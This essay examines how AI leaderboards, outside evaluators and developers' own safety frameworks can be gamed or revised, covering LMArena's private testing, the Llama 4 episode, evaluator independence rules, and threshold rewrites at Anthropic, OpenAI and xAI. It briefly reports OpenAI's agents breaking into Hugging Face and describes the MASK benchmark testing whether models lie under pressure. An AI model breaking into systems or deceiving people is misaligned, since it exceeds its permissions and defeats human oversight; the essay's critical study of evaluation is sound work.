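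The developer should also announce, before it has any results, what would make it retire the test. OpenAI could have said in August 2024 that it would abandon SWE-bench Verified once reviewers found faults in a certain share of the problems, or once models began to reproduce the solutions from memory. OpenAI's ranking in February 2026 would then have mattered much less to anyone judging its reasons for abandoning the test.

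## Leaderboards and outside evaluators

A developer can also leave the testing to outsiders, such as the operator of a public leaderboard or an independent evaluator. The outsiders then decide what to test and what to publish, but most of them depend on developers for models, access or money.

### How votes become a ranking

Researchers at UC Berkeley launched the leaderboard LMArena in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models. As Contrary Research explains, the site hides the models' names while the visitor decides which answer is better.

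LMArena could rank models by how often they win, but that would favor models that had met weak opponents. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method that also serves for ranking sports players. Each model i has a strength π_i, and

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

LMArena estimates the model strengths that best fit all the votes. If three models have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the first should beat the second 67% of the time and the third 80% of the time, even if voters have never compared the first and third directly. LMArena then converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes.

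The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, that visitors keep asking similar kinds of questions, and that a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other. LMArena can undermine these assumptions when it decides who may test unreleased models, which scores to publish, how often each model appears and when to retire it.

### Private testing before Llama 4

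In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how LMArena made these choices between January 2024 and April 2025. Their data covered about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles in early 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' responses to questions about their identity.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private model variants from Meta on LMArena shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. The paper found none from academic laboratories. Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so the counts may be slightly off, but LMArena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its reply to the paper.

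Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles. They disclose this, and their co-authors include academics from Princeton, Stanford and other universities.

A developer that tests many variants and releases only the best one gets an inflated score, for the same reason as a developer that picks its best benchmarks. The size of the effect is disputed, and the paper's own simulations give inconsistent figures. One shows a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and another shows a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

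LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily, and the two incompatible figures support that objection. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. Similarly, a rough calculation suggests that if 50 identical variants each got 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, luck alone would raise the best score by about 14 points.

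Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference is noise because the margins of error overlap. That is true, but a developer that can keep the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Here the higher score may reflect a better model. The main disagreement is over this kind of case, because LMArena thinks it is good if private testing helps developers find their best model. Private testing does little harm beyond the 11 points or so if the variant that wins the most votes is also the most useful, but it can do much more harm if developers can tune variants to voters'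 tastes without making them more useful.

Singh and colleagues tested the second possibility by training three versions of a small model with different amounts of data from the leaderboard. They compared the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the leaderboard, with another AI model as the judge. With no leaderboard data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons against a fixed reference model. When leaderboard data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Its score on the academic test MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

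LMArena answered that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment proves nothing about the leaderboard. However, LMArena published ArenaHard, and Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the human rankings. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train for this kind of question, but the 112% figure can't be converted into leaderboard points.

### Did LMArena follow its own rules?

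Singh and colleagues say that an unstated policy let preferred companies test privately. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows. But it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all providers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not make this clear. LMArena also says that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had learned about private testing only after contacting LMArena in late 2024, so its later access does not show that other small developers knew they could ask.

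On X, LMArena said it had designed the policy to stop developers from reporting their highest test score, because it publishes a score only for the model they release. This answer disappointed the programmer Simon Willison. A developer can see the scores before deciding which model to release, so the policy does not prevent developers from selecting the highest score.

LMArena and the researchers also disagree about how much exposure open models got. LMArena says the researchers put the share at 8.8% when it is really 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

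A more serious question is how LMArena decides which models to show. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve visitors' experience. This is believable, since people who get good answers are more likely to come back. But Singh and colleagues point out that LMArena's founders had proposed showing models more often when their scores were uncertain, which would make the ranking more accurate. LMArena's stated mission is truthful and scientific evaluation, but here it gave up some accuracy to please visitors. The extra battles also gave the large developers more data on what people ask.

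LMArena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The researchers count 80% of proprietary models as retired, compared with 88% to 89% of open ones. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older questions. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model good at Russian would be underrated if LMArena had retired it early.

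In response to the paper, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised to label a new model's score "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer tested more than ten variants at once. A developer that tests ten can avoid the label and still get about two-thirds of the score inflation it would get by luck from testing 50.

Nobody has published internal records that show why LMArena set its rules this way. Singh and colleagues suggest that problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large providers, which wouldn't require bad faith. LMArena says it allows private testing because early feedback benefits developers and the community. It could provide that feedback and still publish every variant's score, as Singh and colleagues recommend. But developers might then stop submitting unreleased models, which would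 give LMArena a practical reason to keep the losing scores private.

### Llama 4 and Yann LeCun's account

In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had done very well on LMArena. The announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version" optimized for conversation, which was not the version people could download. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which no longer names the company, says that a provider tested 27 variants and then made one public, which ranked second.

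Surge AI claims that the tuned version answered even a simple question about the time with lists, bold text and emojis. The company disagreed with 52% of the 500 LMArena votes it checked. Surge AI sells AI training and evaluation data, so it has a reason to criticize free votes from the public, but other people could see the model's style too.

LMArena complained at the time that Meta should have made it clearer that the Maverick model was customized. But in its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The Maverick score is a clear exception, although Meta may have misled LMArena about what it planned to release.

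Meta denied that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, gave an interview about the launch. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes him as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

Insider accounts are rarely available to compare with a company's own. Meta's account and LeCun's are compatible, because a company can pick a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the questions. Meta and LeCun also agree that the model on LMArena was a special version. LeCun adds that Meta did the same on other benchmarks to get better scores. If he is right, Meta submitted the chat version because it expected that version to score well, and its description of the model as an experiment in conversation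 was at best incomplete.

LeCun's statement is one person's account, and the quotation does not show how he knew. He had left Meta by then, which made it easier for him to speak but may also have made him less charitable. Branford and Kraft refer to an "admitted manipulation" of the results, but the remark came from a former employee, not the company. Still, LeCun was in a good position to find out, and the part of his account that outsiders can check, the special version on LMArena, is true.

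### Composite indices

Some leaderboard operators combine several benchmarks into a single number, as Artificial Analysis does in its Intelligence Index. The operator has to choose which benchmarks to include and how much each one counts, and either choice can change how the models rank.

In OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, the leading model depended on the benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with tools, while Astra led by 97.6% to 87.8% on FrontierMath's hardest problems.

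| Contents of the index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HLE and FrontierMath, equal weights | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| HLE 60%, FrontierMath 40% | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| HLE only | 57.2 | 65.0 |

Astra leads with equal weights, but Fable leads once HLE counts for more than about 56% of the total. An operator could also drop FrontierMath for a good reason, which is that Astra has almost reached the maximum score. Fable would then lead by nearly eight points, although neither model had changed. Both models' scores would also fall, so a reader who compared the old index with the new one might think AI had got worse.

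Readers therefore can't easily tell from a new ranking why the operator revised the index. The operator can make its reason easier to check by announcing its criteria in advance, as a developer that retires a benchmark can, and by publishing every model's score under both the old and new versions. Readers could then see which companies gained from the change and whether the operator applied its criteria to every benchmark that met them.

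The operator can also favor some models when it chooses the questions within a benchmark. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that the organizers of HLE kept only questions that five particular models had failed. Those five models were bound to do badly, while an equally good model outside the group could do better. The organizers had an innocent reason for filtering, which was to make the test very hard. Wohnig and colleagues also warn that the curator of a private benchmark has sole control over access, updates and scoring.

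### AEF-1

Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce mostly test whether models are dangerous, often before release. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest.

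The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organizations that Transluce founded and chairs, had already defined independence in its standard, AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. The Forum's members benefit if companies accept their definition, because it qualifies them for the work. But they published the standard nine months before the pledge, so they did not write it in response.

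Under Section 2.2 of the standard, the developer of the system must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares in the evaluator that a competitor of the developer owns.

AEF-1 doesn't ban developers from paying evaluators. SecureBio, a member that helped write the standard, asks some companies to cover the cost of its biosecurity tests. It discloses in its public reports whether it received funding, and it never accepts money that depends on the results.

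On employment, item 5 of section 2.4 asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

The standard also covers access to the model, so SecureBio asks for a version close to the one the developer will release and another without safety filters. If it does not get enough access to judge a risk, it says so in its public report. It lets developers review its reports before publication to identify confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavorable findings.

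These rules require more disclosure than evaluators usually provide. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most existing evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum set stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), no frontier AI company should own or govern such an evaluator or have other significant business with it. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in the letter's main demand, that all frontier companies embed evaluators. But the ban on other business could cost some of them money, which is some evidence that they are sincere.

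### Joe Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman disputes that the Forum's members are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a more detailed critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

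His first objection is that the employment question does not cover people who have recently left a company or may soon join it. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and later contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his old job.

The objection is right that item 5 covers only current employment. But section 2.4 also requires evaluators to disclose any potential conflict, and a recent job at the company under evaluation is clearly one. An evaluator could therefore answer item 5 truthfully and still violate section 2.4.

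Bak-Coleman also cites METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic. During the assessment, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic, and METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. METR described the job talks in the disclosure section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the conflict.

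Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.2 does not prevent this, because a donor who owns shares in a developer is not the developer. The general duty of disclosure could apply, but the evaluator has to decide whether the donor's shares count as a potential conflict, and he says no question in the checklist prompts it to do so. This objection is stronger than the one about employment, because an evaluator knows where its staff used to work but may not know what its donors own.

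A donor's stake in a company does not show which way an evaluation is biased. Shares give the donor a reason to want reassuring results, but many of these charities give money because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and they might welcome alarming results. Bak-Coleman does not identify an evaluation that a donor changed. He relies on a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. An outsider can apply that test only if they know about the stake.

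Another gap in AEF-1 is that it forbids control of an evaluator by the developer under evaluation, but not by that developer's rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company Anthropic had invested in in 2025, would be one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but does not rule out the arrangement. The Forum's September letter closes part of this gap by barring ownership or governance by any frontier company, but it is unclear whether a minority stake counts as ownership. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing in the public announcements shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

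His last major objection is that an evaluator may go easy on a company because it wants to be invited back. AEF-1 can't do much about this, because an evaluator can report too little access this time but can't report an invitation it might lose next year. A company could also stop inviting a critical evaluator without giving a reason.

Employees who speak to evaluators may face similar pressure. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is committed to working with external assessors.

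The Forum referred Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 but does not appear to have otherwise answered him publicly. Some members already went further than the standard. SecureBio has its own conflict-of-interest policy, publishes its own reports alongside the developer's, and keeps some test questions entirely to itself. Another member, the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned before Bak-Coleman's posts that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

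The Forum's letter recommends that each company embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for a single timid evaluator to hide a problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. A single company could then no longer punish an evaluator by withholding its fee, but it could still deny that evaluator access to its next model.

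## The safety thresholds developers set for themselves

An outside evaluator can warn that a model is dangerous, but the company that built the model usually decides how to respond. Most leading developers have published rules for that decision in a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Such a policy needs a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, and a matching safeguard. Someone at the company must then decide whether the test and the safeguard are good enough.

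Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's own experts assess whether a model has reached it. The safeguards include AI classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and measures to prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves the changes after consulting a trust that helps govern the company.

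Any developer with a voluntary framework, including Anthropic, can rewrite a rule that its next model is about to break, so the date of a revision can be as informative as the explanation the company publishes with it.

### Anthropic's first rewrite

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, specified some tests in advance and required a full round of evaluations every three months. It also set a numerical safety margin, so that a test would give warning while a model was still well short of the threshold. Version 2.0, from October 2024, no longer specified the tests and instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also extended the interval to six months and dropped the numerical margin. Anthropic said that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that the three-month schedule had led to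 frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones.

Along with version 2.0, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the safety margin. The new version relaxed the rules on timing and on the margin, so convenience was probably one of the actual reasons for the rewrite. But outsiders would have struggled to discover these lapses, and a company trying to hide its motive would have been unlikely to list them.

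By no longer specifying tests in advance, Anthropic also gave up a way to show that it had not chosen them for their results.

### The insider exemption

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). On 14 May 2025, it changed which thieves its ASL-3 security had to be able to stop. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

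Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote. It argued that the main danger from weapons knowledge comes when many people can use an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on any question) than through theft of the model's weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected on LessWrong that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week before announcing that it met them.

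Anthropic's argument is reasonable but has a gap, because a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people an unguarded model. The argument also does not explain the timing, since Anthropic could have made the same case in October 2024, when it last rewrote the ASL-3 standard, and it mentioned no new evidence in May. The approaching launch is the most likely reason, though no public record shows whether Anthropic would have failed the old standard.

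Seven weeks before the launch, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said the commitment added unnecessary complexity because thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. The policy's changelog records this decision, but the summary on Anthropic's website calls the same version a set of "minor updates" and mentions only the general promise that replaced the commitment.

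Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. It could have used that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work could not keep up. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe,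 and it must then match their safeguards. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, though it added in April that it remains free to pause anyway.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected, because models passed the quick biology tests but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. Second, the US government had come to favor competitiveness over safety rules. Third, no company could meet the highest security requirements alone, and the research organization RAND describes its top security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

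The ambiguity of the thresholds is a reason to rewrite them, but not to drop the pause, since a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could just as well stop. The other two reasons do support dropping it. If careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. This argument also suits a company that wants to keep selling models, but Anthropic was open about the role of competition, so it was not using safety to hide that role.

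The timing also fits Anthropic's account. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and two weeks earlier it had admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for AI research. But Anthropic kept its pledge to pause while its models were far from dangerous and the pledge required nothing of it, then dropped the pledge when it might soon have had to pause.

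People still disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and takes significant responsibility for the change, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in the text that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He also concedes that people could easily think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy to him as conditional on what rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers concluded no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. The old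 policy may have allowed a change like this, but Anthropic let people believe it didn't. Karnofsky's concession on this point is credible because it counts against his own employer.

### A threshold for automated research

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research several times while its models were approaching it.

| Version | When the threshold counts as met |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two separate thresholds: AI can fully automate entry-level research, or it dramatically speeds up the growth of AI capabilities |
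| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with a clarification that "progress" means the capabilities of AI models, not the productivity of researchers |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, probably because of AI, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress |

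Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If the computing power and efficiency behind a model normally improve by a combined factor of 9 each year, doubling the rate means they improve by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year.

The April clarification made a large difference. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model in the autumn of 2026 estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If the threshold had referred to productivity, Anthropic would have far exceeded it by their estimates. However, the February text already referred to AI progress, so the clarification is consistent with it.

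The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement. The change took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's next risk assessment, but Anthropic disclosed it in both the policy and its *Risk Report* (2026). The change probably did not decide the assessment's outcome, because Anthropic's progress was speeding up rather than holding steady.

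The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed these assessments. It had concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not. METR had access to the private version of the report, whose figures implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic's public statement was therefore true, but it did not tell readers how close the company was to its own limit.

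In a broader study published on the same day, 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below 2, so Anthropic had to use its judgment in making the decision.

Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows either basis, and Anthropic chose the less convenient one nine days before a share sale that raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

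This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic reports its position honestly, though it also had other reasons to do so. A company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits, and METR's findings had just made a denial harder to defend. The announcement also had smaller consequences for Anthropic than it once would have, because the threshold no longer triggers an automatic pause. It does require outside review of any heavily redacted risk report and a list of security and monitoring projects. Anthropic had already made progress on some of these projects. In October, for instance, it finished a system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

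Outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic redacted them from METR's work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's findings harder to check. He volunteered a self-interested reason for them, that the details were commercially sensitive, and said the details could also help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible.

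### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and replaced autonomy with a category for AI self-improvement. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

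OpenAI's published reason for dropping persuasion was that its new criteria required a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly, because influence campaigns tend to work slowly and existed long before AI. But the category had also become an obstacle to releasing products. In February 2025, OpenAI kept the model behind its deep research tool out of its developer API while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion. It published the new framework on 15 April and released its o3 model the next day. The criteria are sensible, and OpenAI may have adopted them on their merits, but the timing suggests that convenience had some influence.

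The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public announcement is useful because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI invokes the clause. Anthropic made a similar argument about competition ten months later.

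OpenAI also reduced the testing it required for fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that its list of changes did not mention this reduction. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules again.

### xAI and the MASK benchmark

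A developer can also meet its own threshold by choosing an easy test or a lenient pass mark. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that used the honesty benchmark MASK to decide whether a model was safe to deploy. A model passed if it lied in fewer than half of the test cases.

MASK first uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes. It then puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, such as working as a publicist for a company with something to hide, and checks whether the model contradicts that belief. Honest mistakes do not count as lies, so MASK separates honesty from knowledge better than most tests of truthfulness.

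xAI used the benchmark to address loss of control, the danger that people will no longer be able to direct or stop an AI system. Honesty is relevant to this, since people can't supervise a system that deceives them. But MASK mostly tests whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, and a model could refuse to do that and still resist being shut down.

The pass mark is harder to defend than the choice of benchmark. MASK deliberately puts models under pressure, so a score of 49% does not mean that a model lies half the time in ordinary use. Even so, a limit of 50% permits a great deal of lying. xAI published Grok 4's score of 43% on the same day as the framework, so readers could not tell from the two documents whether it set the limit before it knew the score. Grok 4.1, released that November, was less honest on this measure, scoring 49% in its reasoning mode, but it also passed,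 so the threshold does little to make xAI's models safer.

xAI had a personal connection to the benchmark. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and helped to create MASK, was also an adviser to xAI. He may simply have recommended a test that he knew well and believed in, and MASK's design is good enough that xAI could have chosen it on its merits.

An earlier paper by Hendrycks and his colleagues, *Safetywashing* (2024), combined many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks into a single measure of general capability, then calculated how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. The correlation was high for some, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgment, both at about 0.8. A developer could raise its scores on such tests just by building a more capable model, and then present the improvement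 as progress on safety.

Later work suggests that the problem varies a lot between benchmarks. The MASK paper found that larger models knew more but were not more honest. Desai and colleagues found only weak agreement among safety benchmarks, so the benchmarks cannot all be tracking general capability. A high correlation with general capability is also appropriate for some tests, such as those of whether a model can help to make a weapon, because more capable models are more dangerous in that respect.

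### What the test reports leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three model reports (also called model cards) from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to interpret a test of chemical or biological risk. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

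Sixteen of the 23 items on the checklist were met at least partly by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. OpenAI's best-documented single test met 11 of 20 applicable items at least partly, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met five of 19. None of the reports gave an example question or a full account of how the company had tried to get the best performance out of its model. None specified what evidence would disprove its conclusions about the model's capabilities. Unless a company specifies that evidence, it can keep finding reasons why a model has not crossed a threshold.

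The format of a test can also hide an increase in risk. OpenAI tested o3 on troubleshooting virology experiments, using multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version that required models to identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so o3 had improved at a potentially dangerous skill. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored any advice.

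Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest. At least one of those comparisons is biased in the model's favor, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Still, without the experts' scores, Google's readers could see that Gemini had improved but not that it might be performing at the level of an expert.

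These omissions are not good evidence of concealment. The checklist did not exist when the companies wrote their reports, and each report included useful details that the others lacked. OpenAI, for example, clearly explained how it had changed another test, of laboratory protocols. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that were among the most open about this kind of testing. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing that it was needed, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

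### When a framework costs its author something

A framework is more convincing when it leads a company to give something up. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. The framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. In August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level, it had paused any internal work on the model if that work did not meet stricter controls. It then gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

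OpenAI gave up potential sales by doing this, since security companies would pay for those capabilities. But its agents had broken into Hugging Face seven weeks earlier, so a lower rating would have been hard to defend. The rating was also good advertising for the model, since OpenAI had boasted in the launch post of its perfect score on writing software exploits. And OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the designation. The case shows that a threshold can affect what a company sells and to whom, but OpenAI might have imposed the same restrictions because of the break-in, even without a framework.

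Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds this odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to warrant one. Which risks a company tracks can matter as much as where it sets its thresholds.

Anthropic has made some sacrifices of its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the whole industry to wait 60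 to 90 days. The shorter wait fits Anthropic's February 2026 policy, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks everyone should do, but it is only a fraction of the delay Anthropic recommends for all.

The essay *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when the training starts. It nevertheless accepts that the company did move something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow the company's progress relative to competitors. The safety explanation is more credible because Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a drawback.

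In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Earlier, he had answered criticisms from Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, with a list of Anthropic's sacrifices, including the delayed release of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei conceded a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz does not think any of them was a scheme, but he believes that other legitimate considerations compelled several of them.

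Some of the most persuasive evidence of Anthropic's candor is a disclosure that brought it no obvious benefit. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. The disclosure also shows how little a written safeguard guarantees, because for those eleven months Anthropic believed it had better protection than it did.

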